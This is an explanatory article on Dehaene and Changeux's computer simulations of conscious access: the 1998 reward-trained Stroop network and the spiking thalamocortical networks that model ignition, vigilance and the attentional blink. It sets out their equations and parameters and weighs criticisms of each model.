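# Dehaene and Changeux's computer simulations of the global workspace

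## What the simulations were meant to explain

Between 1998 and 2005, the French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux published three computer simulations of conscious access, the step at which a person becomes able to report information and use it for many purposes. Each simulation is a network of artificial neurons meant to explain a well-known laboratory finding about what people notice or what takes them effort.

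In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (1998), Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux trained a network on the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In 2003, Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux built a network of neurons that fire individual spikes, as brain cells do, and used it to reproduce the attentional blink, in which people who have just caught one target in a rapid stream often miss a second that follows closely. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005), Dehaene and Changeux used a similar spiking network to study activity that arises without a stimulus. They offered the result as an explanation of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible stimulus while the mind is occupied with something else. The central event in both spiking networks is ignition,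 a sudden, self-sustaining rise in activity in linked areas that code for the same content, during which competing codes are suppressed.

### Conscious access

The word "conscious" has several meanings, and the simulations mostly concern conscious access. In the medical sense, a person is conscious when awake, and Dehaene and Changeux call this general level of arousal vigilance. Conscious access is consciousness of a particular content, which Dehaene calls the transitive meaning of the word in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, a lecture at the Collège de France. His example is a driver who suddenly realises that the fuel warning light is on. The driver was awake all along, but he can now mention the light, remember it and start looking for a petrol station.

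The evidence for access is what people report. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) treat these reports as the data a theory has to explain, whether or not they are accurate. If a patient reports floating faces, the theory has to explain why the patient's brain produces that report.

A harder question is why experience accompanies this processing at all. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that two brains could match atom for atom while only one was conscious. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as an extreme view, and postulate instead that the global availability of information "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". Another philosopher, Ned Block, raises a more empirical objection. People who are briefly shown an array of letters say they saw all of it, but can name only the row or column that a cue picks out afterwards,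 so perhaps experience is richer than report. In *The Neuronal Workspace Model* (2008), Changeux and Dehaene answer that the unreported letters are preconscious, meaning that they are strong enough to gain access but have not gained it. A simulation of access can't decide between these positions, because a network that correctly reproduces which stimuli people report would do so whether or not people also experience the unreported ones.

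The simulations could hope to explain the difference that conscious access makes. Experiments had shown how demanding this task was, because so much processing happens without access. In one study that Dehaene and Naccache describe, people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before each target, the screen showed another number, so briefly and so closely surrounded by other images that nobody saw it. The hidden number still sped up the response when it was close in value to the target, and it produced measurable activity in motor cortex. People had therefore perceived the number, processed its meaning and prepared a movement unconsciously.

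Dehaene and colleagues point out that seeing takes an enormous amount of computation but no effort, while subtracting 9 from 37 takes hardly any computation but does require effort. The difficulty of the computation therefore doesn't determine whether a task needs conscious access. Dehaene and Naccache tentatively suggest that people need access to hold on to information after the stimulus has gone, to combine mental operations in a new way, and to start an action spontaneously. They support the last point with blindsight, a condition in which damage to visual cortex leaves patients blind in part of the visual field. Some of these patients point accurately at objects they say they cannot see when an experimenter makes them guess, but they never reach for such objects unprompted.

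### From Baars's workspace to a claim about neurons

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in the late 1980s in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. He divided the mind into one global workspace and many processors, which are specialised, automatic networks for tasks such as naming words or detecting colour. Many processors can run at once, but the workspace has limited capacity and makes one content at a time available to all of them. On Baars's account, that content is what the person is conscious of.

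Baars's global workspace theory was psychological and included rather little anatomical detail. He placed the workspace in the reticular formation, a brainstem system that regulates arousal, and in parts of the thalamus, the structure through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. He added in passing that "it is possible that corticocortical connections should also be included". Dehaene and Changeux made this suggestion their main claim. In their version, the workspace relies on workspace neurons, whose long-range excitatory connections link distant processors.

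They also specified which cells these are. The cortex is layered, and most of the long fibres between its areas start from pyramidal cells, its main excitatory cells, in layers 2 and 3. Maps that the anatomist Constantin von Economo published in 1929 show that these layers are especially rich in pyramidal cells in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, and in the inferior parietal cortex, further back. Dehaene and colleagues proposed that an area contributes to the workspace in proportion to the share of its pyramidal cells that lie in layers 2 and 3. On this view, no single area houses the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache add that its boundaries shift from moment to moment as circuits join and drop out.

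Later anatomical work supports the proposal's claim about wiring. In his lecture, Dehaene cites a 2013 review of macaque studies that used tracers to follow fibres from one cortical area to another. The review identified a core of frontal, parietal and superior temporal areas with 92 per cent of the possible connections present, compared with 66 per cent across the cortex. These dense connections show only that the areas can exchange signals, and no wiring diagram could establish that this exchange amounts to conscious access.

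Dehaene and colleagues also assumed that the workspace holds only one pattern at a time, though several representations can coexist inside the processors. When some workspace neurons become active together, inhibition silences the rest. They further assumed that workspace neurons regulate their own input through descending connections, which amplify signals from some processors and suppress signals from others. This is their account of attention, and the Stroop simulation uses it.

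Five kinds of processor connect to the workspace. Perceptual circuits supply the present state of the outside world, and long-term memory circuits supply past events. Motor circuits prepare actions, including speech, which is why a person can report whatever occupies the workspace. Evaluation circuits attach a positive or negative value to the current content. Attention circuits let the focus of attention shift without any outward movement. Some other circuits are not connected to the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest as an example the brainstem system that controls blood pressure, whose workings nobody can introspect.

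The simulations contain much less than the full scheme. The 1998 network has units for words, colours and spoken names, and a reward signal. The two spiking networks have a short chain of sensory and higher areas but no evaluation circuit. None of the three includes a long-term memory for past events, so that part of the scheme remained a proposal.

### Artificial neurons and learning by reward

An artificial neuron, in its simplest form, is a number representing the activity of a cell or a small group of cells. In the 1998 network, each unit represents about a hundred real neurons. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the sending unit affects the receiving one. To update a unit, the program multiplies each incoming activity by its weight, combines the results and converts them into a new activity level between 0 and 1. The neurons in the 2003 and 2005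 networks are more like biological neurons. Each has a voltage that changes from millisecond to millisecond, and it emits a spike when the voltage crosses a threshold.

Some connections between neurons excite and others inhibit. If two groups of neurons inhibit each other, the more active group tends to silence the other. If two groups excite each other, their activity can outlast the input that started it. The workspace hypothesis needs both arrangements, because mutual inhibition creates a competition that limits the workspace to one content, and mutual excitation keeps that content active.

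Learning consists of changing the weights. In the 1998 network, it depends on a reward that the program supplies after each response, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Connections between excitatory units that were active together strengthen after a right answer and weaken after a wrong one. The reward contains no information about what the correct answer would have been or the rule behind it, so the network has to find the rule by trial and error.

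### The three tasks as a participant meets them

In the Stroop task, participants see a colour word and have to name the colour of its ink, so they should say "red" when the word "green" is printed in red. Reading the word aloud is easy even when the ink conflicts with it, but naming the ink is harder because people read words far more often than they name colours and have to suppress the habit of reading.

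Dehaene and Naccache describe a 1995 experiment by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz that links this kind of control to conscious access. Participants classified a string of characters as red or green just after the word RED or GREEN had appeared, and on 75 per cent of trials the word named the wrong colour. Participants who could see the word learned to expect the opposite colour, and became faster on conflicting trials than on matching ones. When a mask hid the word, it still affected their responses, but they could not use it strategically and showed only the ordinary Stroop effect, responding more slowly on conflicting trials.

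In attentional blink experiments, participants watch letters or words flash by one after another in the same place and look for two targets, T1 and T2. Dehaene (2026) shows a version that he and Sergent used, in which strings such as DZVK and CVGR were mixed with a T1 such as OXXO and, three or eight screens away, a T2 such as CINQ (French for "five"). Participants then moved a cursor along a scale to show how clearly they had seen T2. People often miss T2 when it comes between about 100 and 500 milliseconds after T1, but they see it well enough when it coincides with T1 or arrives long after it. Neither a weak stimulus nor a simple overload of the eye can therefore be the cause.

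*Assessing Consciousness* (2005), a summary published on the same day as the 2005 simulation, gives walking into a parking meter as an everyday example of inattentional blindness. In Arien Mack and Irvin Rock's laboratory experiments, which Dehaene and Naccache recount, participants made a demanding visual judgement about one part of a display. On a single trial, something else appeared elsewhere, typically for 200 milliseconds, which is ample time to see it. A large percentage of participants failed to report it and still denied that anything had been there when asked. In some conditions, people missed a large black circle shown for 700 milliseconds at the centre of their gaze. Yet unseen words still had an effect, making participants more likely to use them later to complete word fragments.

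Mack and Rock's participants were busy with an assigned task, but the network in the 2005 simulation has none. A burst of its own spontaneous activity takes the place of the absorbing judgement. Dehaene and Changeux acknowledge this difference and predict from it that a train of thought unrelated to anything in view can also briefly blind a person.

### Earlier networks and two kinds of model

Dehaene and Changeux spent a decade modelling the functions of the prefrontal cortex before they modelled conscious access. Their 1989 network performs a delayed-response task, in which the response must wait until after a cue has vanished. It showed how a group of neurons could keep a memory active during the delay and introduced the reward-based learning rule that the 1998 network reuses. In 1991 they modelled the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and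 must work out from feedback alone when the rule has changed. That network generated candidate rules through spontaneous activity and selected among them by reward, which came either from outside or from an internal evaluation of the current rule. Their 1997 model performed the Tower of London, a puzzle in which a person plans several moves ahead to rearrange coloured beads on pegs into a target pattern. It added a hierarchy, with plans at the top and individual movements at the bottom.

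The 1998 network keeps the sustained activity and trial-and-error search of earlier models. According to Dehaene and colleagues, it improves on the 1989 and 1991 networks by learning its task without units wired beforehand to represent the right rule. But its workspace lacks the nested levels of the 1997 planner, and they list this among the model's shortcomings.

In 2008, Changeux and Dehaene sorted their simulations into two types. Type 1 models, such as the Stroop network and its predecessors, are coarse but perform a whole task from stimulus to response. Their units are so simple that the program can run hundreds of trials, enough for the network to learn. Type 2 models, the spiking networks of 2003 and 2005, include layers of cortex, several kinds of receptor and realistic delays, and their output can be compared with recordings from real neurons. However, they model only a fragment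 of the workspace and don't perform a task. Changeux and Dehaene write that they had not found it possible to build a useful model of tasks like the Stroop at the level of spiking neurons, so the network that learns from its mistakes is a separate program from the networks that ignite.

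## Building and training the 1998 Stroop network

The 1998 network can read colour words and name colours before any training, because Dehaene and colleagues wired in both abilities by hand. It has to learn to name the ink colour when the word names a different colour.

### The naming paths and the workspace

Dehaene and colleagues gave the network four input units for colour words, four for ink colours, and four naming units for the possible answers. Processor units for words and colours lie between the input and naming units. The connections run one to one, so the word "red" and red ink both excite the naming unit for "red". The connections on the word side are stronger, to represent the habit of reading. The naming units inhibit one another.

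These paths can handle two easy tasks without help. When the network receives a colour and no word, the right name becomes active. When it has to read a word in conflicting ink, activation of the word's name rises faster and higher than that of the ink's name and quickly extinguishes it. The word's name also wins when the task is to name the ink, so the answer is wrong.

The workspace units can change this result. They excite one another and have connections to and from the processors. The program assigns these connections at random but in patches, so each processor tends to send connections to one region of the workspace and receive them from the same region, with a probability that follows a bell curve. Two particular units rarely connect in both directions, but a region that receives input from several colour units will very probably send connections back to them.

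Each element of the network, in both the processors and the workspace, consists of an excitatory unit and two inhibitory units. The processing inhibitory unit subtracts from the activity of its targets and takes part in ordinary competition. The gating inhibitory unit scales its target's response to other inputs up or down. The network needs gating units because all descending connections from the workspace are excitatory, like the long-range fibres of the cortex. To suppress a processor that handles words, the workspace has to excite the gating units that inhibit it.

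### Gating by descending signals

An inhibitory unit converts its total input into an activity level with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x). An excitatory unit keeps two totals. The descending total, D, collects signals from higher levels, and the ascending total, A, collects everything else. The unit's activity S is then

S = sigmoid(A × F(D))

F approaches 0 when D is strongly negative, equals 1 when D is 0 and approaches 2 when D is strongly positive. The workspace can therefore cancel a processor's input or nearly double it, but it cannot replace missing input, because F would then multiply zero.

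Dehaene and colleagues specify only the shape of F and these three values. One function that fits is F(x) = 2/(1 + e^−x). To see its effect, suppose that a colour unit has an ascending total of 1 and a competing word unit has a total of 2. (These inputs, the descending signals and the choice of F are illustrative and do not come from the simulation.)

| Unit | A | Output when D = 0 | D from the workspace | F(D) | New output |
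|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 0.73 | +2 | 1.76 | 0.85 |
| Word | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The word unit still receives twice as much input as the colour unit, but the colour unit is now more active. Competition among the naming units can then turn this lead into a clear answer.

Under the printed equation, a fully suppressed unit remains half active, because when F falls to 0, so does A × F, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. If other units have already inhibited it, making A negative, suppression even raises its activity. With A at −2, a descending signal of −2 raises the output from 0.12 to 0.38. Someone rebuilding the network would probably want to add a negative bias, a constant that keeps a unit's activity low at rest.

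### What changes after a right or wrong answer

The reward R, which is +1 or −1, changes the long-term weights between excitatory units by the rule

Δw = ε × R × S_pre × (2 × S_post − 1)

Here S_pre is the activity of the sending unit, S_post is the activity of the receiving unit, and ε sets the speed of learning. The term in brackets is positive when the receiving unit is more than half active and negative when it is less. After a correct answer, connections from an active unit to other active units strengthen, while those to quiet units weaken. An error reverses both changes, which also makes the network slightly more likely to try a different answer. Weights stay between 0 and 7, a ceiling that Dehaene and colleagues chose arbitrarily. The paper's text does not give the value of ε, the size of the workspace or the starting weights, so a rebuilt network could match the original's behaviour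 but not its exact run.

Vigilance, V, acts as a descending signal on every workspace unit. It falls by 0.1V after a correct answer and rises by 0.5(1 − V) after an error, so errors mobilise the workspace faster than correct answers release it. If V starts at 0.2, one error raises it to 0.6 and a second to 0.8. It then takes about 13 correct answers in a row to bring V back to 0.2.

High vigilance alone might only strengthen the pattern that had just produced the error. To prevent this, each excitatory connection has a short-term multiplier. After an error, the multiplier halves if the units at both ends were more than half active. In every other case, it recovers by a fifth of its distance from 1. A multiplier that drops from 1 to 0.5 rises to 0.6 after one correct answer and 0.68 after two. The halving removes much of the excitation that sustained the failed pattern, so another can take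 over.

Dehaene and colleagues suggest a molecular basis for this rule. Some receptors can change shape and temporarily stop responding. A diffuse reward signal could push these receptors into or out of that unresponsive state if it arrives while the neuron still carries a chemical trace of recent activity. The simulation contains only the multiplier, not the proposed chemistry.

### The 200-trial run

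The published run has 200 trials, and the first 20 are routine. If vigilance starts high, some workspace activity appears, but the naming paths work without it, and vigilance falls without harming performance. Twenty correct answers in a row would reduce vigilance to about 12 per cent of its starting value.

After trial 20, the program switches without warning to rewarding the name of the ink instead of the word. The network continues to read the word and makes a series of errors. Vigilance jumps, and the workspace becomes active in one pattern after another. This search lasts about 30 trials. Patterns that produce the wrong name tend not to return, and eventually a pattern that produces the right name stabilises.

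The successful pattern excites the colour processors and also excites the gating units that suppress the word processors. Strong connections among its own units keep it active between trials, so the network does not have to find it again each time. Dehaene and colleagues repeated the simulation with different initial connections and always obtained a pattern of this kind, after roughly 5 to 50 trials, though its exact members varied. (Changeux and Dehaene later wrote that the pattern amplifies the word units relative to the colour units, which must be a slip, since that would produce the wrong answer.)

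Dehaene and colleagues call the patchy wiring the crucial factor. If every workspace unit connected evenly to all the processors, any active pattern would tend to affect words and colours alike. With patchy wiring, some regions favour colours and others suppress words by chance from the start, so the network only has to select and stabilise a suitable combination.

For some time after the search, correct performance depends on the workspace. Its activity stays high even on occasional trials where word and ink agree. A run of correct answers lowers vigilance, and any lapse in workspace activity immediately causes an error, which strongly reactivates the workspace. Meanwhile, the long-term learning rule strengthens the connections from colours to names and weakens those from words to names. The network answers correctly without workspace activity for longer and longer stretches, until the processors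 can do the task alone.

This last phase differs from human practice in two ways. The network becomes fluent at naming ink by weakening the connections it uses for reading, whereas people who practise the Stroop task can still read. The network also changes very quickly. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, describe an experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar in which people learned to use colour words as names for unfamiliar shapes. The shape names did not interfere with naming the shapes' ink colours after one day of practice, interfered somewhat after five days, and interfered strongly only after 20 days at 144 trials per shape per day.

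Even plain colour naming needs the workspace when there is a delay between stimulus and response. The direct path from a colour to its name depends on the input, so its activity fades once the colour disappears. If the workspace is active, mutual excitation between it and the processors can keep the answer available for some time.

### Predictions for brain imaging

Dehaene and colleagues used the run to predict when brain areas rich in workspace neurons should be active. These areas should be quiet during routine tasks and become active suddenly when a new task begins. Their activity should vary from trial to trial during the search, remain high and stable while the task takes effort, and fade as the task becomes routine. It should return sharply after an error and persist through a delay. While active, these areas should amplify activity in whichever specialised areas the task requires.

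The paper cites studies showing this profile in two regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Both are active during the Stroop task and other demanding tasks. Their activity increases with difficulty, declines with practice, and recovers when something new happens. Activity in the anterior cingulate closely tracks errors, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex becomes active when people sorting cards have to look for a new rule. Both regions can also stay active without a stimulus, for example during a delay or mental arithmetic.

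All of these results predate the paper, so they show that the network is consistent with what researchers already knew. Some of the network's other predictions could more easily have proved wrong. Long-distance coherence between brain signals should increase during effortful tasks. Researchers should be able to use single-cell recordings to distinguish gating neurons, which are active only during effortful suppression, from inhibitory neurons, which are active in any kind of processing. The chemical pathways that carry reward and vigilance signals should specifically target workspace neurons.

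Changeux and Dehaene report a 2006 imaging experiment by Landmann and colleagues that gave people a problem much like the network's. Participants had to discover a hidden sequence of four key presses by trial and error and then repeat it. Activity in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex rose suddenly during the search and dropped sharply once the sequence became routine. But the drop came early when participants could deduce the answer before the final reward. The 1998 network could not reproduce this early drop because its vigilance falls only after an external reward.

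Another possible explanation for the anterior cingulate's response to errors is that this region detects conflict. *A neural network model of mathematics anxiety* attributes this proposal to Botvinick and colleagues, who measured conflict in their own Stroop models as the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. In their account, conflict on one trial increases control on later ones. Such a system can react to a difficult trial that ends in a correct answer, whereas vigilance in the 1998 network can only fall after a correct answer. When word and ink agree on an easy trial within a hard block, conflict drops, but workspace activity in the 1998 network stays high.

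### How much the designers built in

Dehaene and colleagues claim to have avoided prewired rule units, in contrast to their own earlier networks and two Stroop models by other researchers. Both of the other researchers' models do contain such units or something close to them.

The model by Cohen and colleagues has one unit for the instruction to name colours and another for the instruction to read words. Processing units start with a negative bias that makes them unresponsive. Activating an instruction unit cancels the bias in the corresponding path, so attention is additive, whereas in the 1998 network it is multiplicative. The strengths of the connections from the instruction units were fixed in the published simulations, although Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote other simulations in which the model learned them.

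*A Production System Model of Cognitive Impairments Following Frontal Lobe Damage* (Kimberg and Farah, 1992) presents an early version of the second model, a set of IF-THEN rules. One rule names the colour and another names the word. The modellers set the task by strengthening the link between the task and the relevant attribute, and simulate brain damage by weakening such links.

The 1998 network does begin with no unit that stands for "name the ink", as claimed, but its designers supplied much of the solution. The network already has separate paths for words and colours, both ending in the right names, and a gating mechanism that can turn either path up or down. The reward on every trial depends on the rule, though the network is never given the rule itself. The patchy wiring also makes it very likely that a suitable pattern exists before training begins. Training then has to find a way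 to favour one of the two paths.

Cohen and colleagues built the instructions into their model as explicit task units, but the model learned the reading habit because they trained it on words ten times as often as on colours. Dehaene and colleagues instead set the strength of the habit by hand and let their network learn the task. Some later models also use task units. The Stroop model in *Computational Investigations of Learning and Synchronization in Cognitive Control* (2022) has two, as well as larger starting weights for words.

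The 1998 network has no instruction units, so it can't be told what to do. A human participant told to "name the ink" can usually comply at once, but the network has to make errors until it finds the rule, which makes its search more like card sorting than like an ordinary Stroop session. Bridewell and Isaac (2021), in *Apophatic science*, write that its period of error and effort closely mirrors the human pattern, but the best-known human result is a delay. In the studies that Cohen and colleagues review, a conflicting word typically slows colour naming by about 100 milliseconds, and a matching word speeds it up by about 20 to 50. Cohen and colleagues' model reproduces both effects and the difference in size between them. Dehaene and colleagues report errors, vigilance and unit activity, but no reaction times.

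Bridewell and Isaac conclude from the 1998 network that a system can learn the Stroop task without explicit rules, and that Stroop-like behaviour does not require conscious awareness. The simulation supports the first conclusion but provides no evidence for or against the second. The second depends on their method, which stipulates that every computer model is unconscious so that modellers will keep looking for what is missing.

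In their review *Consciousness*, Maia and Cleeremans (2005) object to the division between processors and workspace. They point out that the workspace models work by biased competition, in which signals from higher areas help one representation defeat others. Many models of attention and working memory use the same principle without claiming to explain consciousness. Maia and Cleeremans also doubt that the brain contains strongly isolated processors, because dense connections run in both directions at every level of the cortex, though they allow that the disagreement may be one of emphasis. This objection matters for the Stroop network, which can perform its easy tasks without the workspace only because it has two separate, ready-made paths.

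A stricter test of flexibility would be whether experience with some tasks helps the network with new ones. The later paper *Prefrontal cortex and flexible cognitive control* presents a model in which broad experience produces rule-like prefrontal representations that carry over to new tasks. Dehaene and colleagues gave the 1998 network only variants of one task, and they acknowledge that they had not yet established how varied its initial wiring must be for it to learn several tasks.

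Dehaene and Changeux list other omissions besides the missing hierarchy of plans. The network has no mechanism for detecting novelty, which they would place in the hippocampus, so it registers a change of task only after getting an answer wrong. It also has no representation of itself. They suggest connecting one to the workspace in future so that the simulated organism could reflect on its own internal processes. Vigilance rises and falls with the network's errors, but no unit represents that the network is making an effort, and it can report only the names of four colours.

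## Building the spiking network and producing ignition and blindness

The 2003 and 2005 simulations use the same basic network. Dehaene and Changeux took the electrical constants of its neurons and synapses unchanged from earlier publications.

### A neuron that fires spikes

Inputs push each neuron's voltage, V, up or down. When V passes −48 millivolts (mV), the neuron fires a spike, V drops to −80 mV, and the neuron can't fire again for 4 milliseconds (ms). This is an integrate-and-fire neuron. Between spikes, V follows the equation

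C dV/dt = −g_leak(V − V_rest) − I_AMPA − I_NMDA − I_GABA − I_SRA − I_NaP − I_KS − I_input − I_neuromodul

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The leak term pulls V back towards −67 mV, with a time constant of 10 ms. The remaining terms are currents.

| Current | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| I_AMPA | Excitatory neurons in the same column or the level below | Fast excitation, peaking after about 1 ms |
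| I_NMDA | Excitatory neurons at higher levels | Slow excitation, peaking after about 10 ms and fading over tens of milliseconds |
| I_GABA | Inhibitory neurons | Inhibition, peaking after about 2 ms |
| I_SRA | The neuron's own recent spikes (excitatory cortical neurons only) | Makes further spikes harder |
| I_NaP, I_KS | Sodium and potassium channels in the neuron's membrane | Can make V oscillate without a stimulus |
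| I_input | The stimulus (thalamic neurons at the lowest level only) | Excitation |
| I_neuromodul | Arousal systems, mainly in the brainstem | Excitation, which sets vigilance |

Because the equation subtracts I_neuromodul, a more negative value excites the neuron more and so represents greater vigilance. If only the leak opposed it, a current of −1.0 μA/cm² would raise the resting voltage from −67 to −57 mV, about halfway to the spike threshold.

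Each synaptic current is a sum over all the neurons that send signals to the cell. For AMPA, the standard form is

I_AMPA = Σ g_j × h_j(t − delay_j) × (V − V_AMPA)

Here g_j is the strength of the connection from neuron j, h_j is that neuron's spike train smoothed by the receptor's rise and decay, and V_AMPA is 0 mV. The printed formula for the time at which a synapse's response peaks gives a negative time, which would turn excitation into inhibition if someone rebuilding the network copied it. The usual expression is ln(τ2/τ1) × τ1τ2/(τ2 − τ1), where τ1 is the rise constant and τ2 is the decay constant.

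The NMDA current has an additional factor, 1/(1 + 0.28e^(−V/16.1)), which rises from about 0.05 at −67 mV to 0.15 at −48 mV. The current also gets smaller as V approaches 0 mV, which partly offsets this rise. As a result, a top-down signal produces about twice as much current in a neuron on the verge of firing as in one at rest. As in the Stroop network, top-down signals have their greatest effect where there is already some activity to amplify.

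### Columns and levels

A thalamocortical column contains 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons. They form four groups of 30: the upper (supragranular), middle (layer IV) and lower (infragranular) layers of the cortex, and a matching part of the thalamus. Where the wiring scheme allows a connection between two neurons, the program makes it with a probability of 60 per cent. Strengths and delays vary randomly by about 10 per cent around these averages:

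| From | To | Receptor | Strength (mS/cm²) | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | Layer IV | AMPA | 0.20 | 3 |
| Thalamus | Lower layer | AMPA | 0.10 | 3 |
| Layer IV | Upper layer | AMPA | 0.15 | 2 |
| Upper layer | Lower layer | AMPA | 0.10 | 2 |
| Lower layer | Layer IV and upper layer | AMPA | 0.05 | 7 |
| Lower layer | Thalamus | AMPA | 0.075 | 8 |
| Inhibitory neurons | Same layer, same column | GABA | 0.12 | 2 |
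| Inhibitory neurons | Same layer, competing column | GABA | 0.60 | 2 |
| Upper layer | Layer IV, next level up | AMPA | 0.05 | 3 |
| Upper and lower layers | Same layers at all lower levels, same stimulus | NMDA | 0.05 | 8 to 14 |
| Upper and lower layers | Same layers at all lower levels, any stimulus | NMDA | 0.025 | 8 to 14 |

The full network has 960 neurons arranged in four levels, A to D, with two columns at each level. Changeux and Dehaene identify A and B with primary and secondary visual areas, and C and D with higher association areas, including temporal and frontal cortex. At each level, one column codes for the first stimulus and the other for the second, so the columns are named A1 and A2, B1 and B2, and so on.

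Bottom-up signals travel up one level at a time. Top-down signals go from each level to every level below it and are slower and more diffuse. The two columns within A do not inhibit each other, nor do the two within B, so these areas can process both stimuli at the same time. In C and D, the columns compete through inhibitory connections five times as strong as those within a column.

### The vigilance threshold

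Without a stimulus, a single neuron stays at rest until I_neuromodul reaches about −1.1. Its voltage then immediately begins to oscillate 30 to 35 times a second, a frequency that changes only slowly as the current increases further. The size of the oscillation grows continuously from zero, in proportion to the square root of how far the current is past the threshold. This change is called a Hopf bifurcation. A bifurcation is any qualitative change in a system's behaviour when a quantity passes a critical value.

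In a whole column, the oscillations begin at about −0.8, because the neurons differ slightly and the most excitable ones start early. Spikes follow at about −0.9 and couple the neurons, so the column produces bursts of synchronised activity that last 100 to 150 ms and then fade.

Dehaene and Changeux also tested whether these rhythms depend on neurons that oscillate by themselves. They removed the two currents responsible and made each neuron's spike threshold fluctuate at random. A single neuron then had no preferred frequency, but a column of neurons still oscillated at 40 to 45 cycles a second. This is because a signal takes 15 ms to travel from the thalamus through the three cortical layers and back, and the neurons need about another 10 ms to respond, so activity tends to recur every 25 ms.

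Dehaene and Changeux propose that the onset of these oscillations corresponds to waking up. On this account, wakefulness has a definite threshold but comes in degrees once a person has crossed it. They expect the result to hold beyond their network, because Hopf bifurcations occur in a wide variety of systems. A model of anaesthesia by Steyn-Ross and colleagues instead predicts that the power of brain rhythms jumps at the threshold, so recordings could in principle decide between the two models. The simulation is less informative about sleep, because it includes no mechanism for the slow rhythms of the sleeping brain.

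### Ignition

In an isolated column, firing stops soon after the stimulus does, because the internal loops are too weak to sustain it. When long-distance connections link the columns, a very brief stimulus still produces only a short pulse that travels up the levels. But if the stimulus lasts long enough, the higher levels become active enough to excite the lower ones in return, and these then send more excitation upwards. The result is ignition, in which all the columns that code for the stimulus fire together for 200 to 300 ms while the competing columns in C and D fall silent. At level A, ignition produces two peaks of firing, one when the stimulus arrives and another when the top-down signals return.

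When Dehaene and Changeux disabled the top-down connections, the first peak remained but the second disappeared, and firing again lasted only as long as the stimulus. As they made the connections weaker or sparser, a stimulus had to last longer to cause ignition, until eventually no stimulus could. This is strong evidence that ignition in the network depends on the top-down connections, because the rest of the wiring stayed the same.

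The minimum duration also depends on vigilance. At a neuromodulatory current of −1.0, a 5 ms stimulus can be enough. The threshold rises to about 15 ms at −0.8 and to more than 30 ms at −0.6. At still lower vigilance, even a long, intense stimulus activates only the thalamus and the first cortical stages of level A. Dehaene and Changeux found the threshold very sensitive to both vigilance and the strength of the top-down connections, so the trend matters more than the exact figures.

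At the −0.6 setting, the network has no spontaneous spikes or oscillations, but a stimulus can still ignite it. Dehaene and Changeux tentatively compare this to the minimally conscious state, in which severely brain-injured patients show fluctuating signs of perceiving their surroundings.

Near the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes does not. Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-ms stimulus 100 times with the current at −0.9. The first peak appeared on most trials, even at level D. The second peak was either strong or almost absent, so the distribution of firing rates between 75 and 225 ms after the stimulus had two humps. They counted a peak above 40 spikes a second as ignition and one below 15 as a failure. The average voltages on the two kinds of trial were nearly the same until about 110 ms, when they diverged sharply.

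This version of the program contains no moment-to-moment randomness, so the differences came from the state of the network when the stimulus arrived. Dehaene and Changeux tested several simple measures of that state and found that the phase of the oscillation in A1 predicted the outcome. Ignition was more likely if the first spikes arrived when the neurons were already close to firing. Average firing rate, average voltage and the size of the oscillations did not predict the outcome. The mechanism makes sense, but the statistical evidence is weak (p < 0.045, after a search through several candidates).

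Ignition is a different kind of transition from waking up. Oscillations grow gradually from zero as vigilance crosses its threshold, but firing rates, oscillations and synchrony all jump to much higher values when a stimulus crosses the ignition threshold. Dehaene and Changeux therefore hold that people can be more or less awake, but that a particular stimulus either gains conscious access or doesn't.

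Ignition ends because the neurons adapt. Each spike adds 0.01 mS/cm² to a conductance that pulls the neuron towards −70 mV and decays with a time constant of 200 ms. At a steady 50 spikes a second, this conductance would level off at about 0.1 mS/cm², as large as the leak. When Dehaene and Changeux removed adaptation, the activity continued more or less for ever, and intermediate settings changed how long it lasted. They therefore treat the duration of 200 to 300 ms as only indicative. They consider it a generic result that a brief stimulus strong enough to cause ignition produces activity of roughly fixed duration, however long the stimulus lasted.

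In one set of runs, this fixed duration was about 230 ms. Longer stimuli produced activity that lasted as long as the stimulus, because by then the neurons had adapted and could not keep firing by themselves. Dehaene and Changeux compare these runs with a 1970 experiment by Robert Efron, in which people judged every flash below a critical length to last about 130 ms and judged longer flashes accurately. The network shows the same pattern, but its critical duration is almost twice as long. Dehaene and Changeux also leave open whether the human effect arises from global loops, since local processes in the visual system could cause it.

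### Why the second target disappears

The 2003 simulation of the attentional blink presents two targets, T1 and T2, to a network already in an oscillating waking state. According to Changeux and Dehaene, when T1 is presented alone, it sends a burst of activity from A1 up to D1, and the returning signals cause sustained firing in A1 and B1 about 80 ms later. If T2 comes long after T1, this activity has died down by then, and T2 ignites its own columns in the same way.

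At a short lag, T2 arrives while C1 and D1 are still firing. A2 and B2 respond normally because A1 and B1 do not inhibit them, but C1 and D1 suppress C2 and D2, so the activity goes no further. Without top-down amplification from C2 and D2, the response in A2 and B2 ends after its first peak. The network has processed T2 at its sensory levels, but the authors interpret the result as a failure to perceive it.

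People usually see T2 when it coincides with T1, and Changeux and Dehaene report that T2 also produces sustained firing in the network then. Presumably T1 has not yet taken over C and D. It is less clear how both targets could ignite, since the higher columns inhibit each other and, in the theory, only one representation can occupy the workspace at a time. In their chapter, Changeux and Dehaene do not explain whether the targets ignite together, one after the other, or on different trials.

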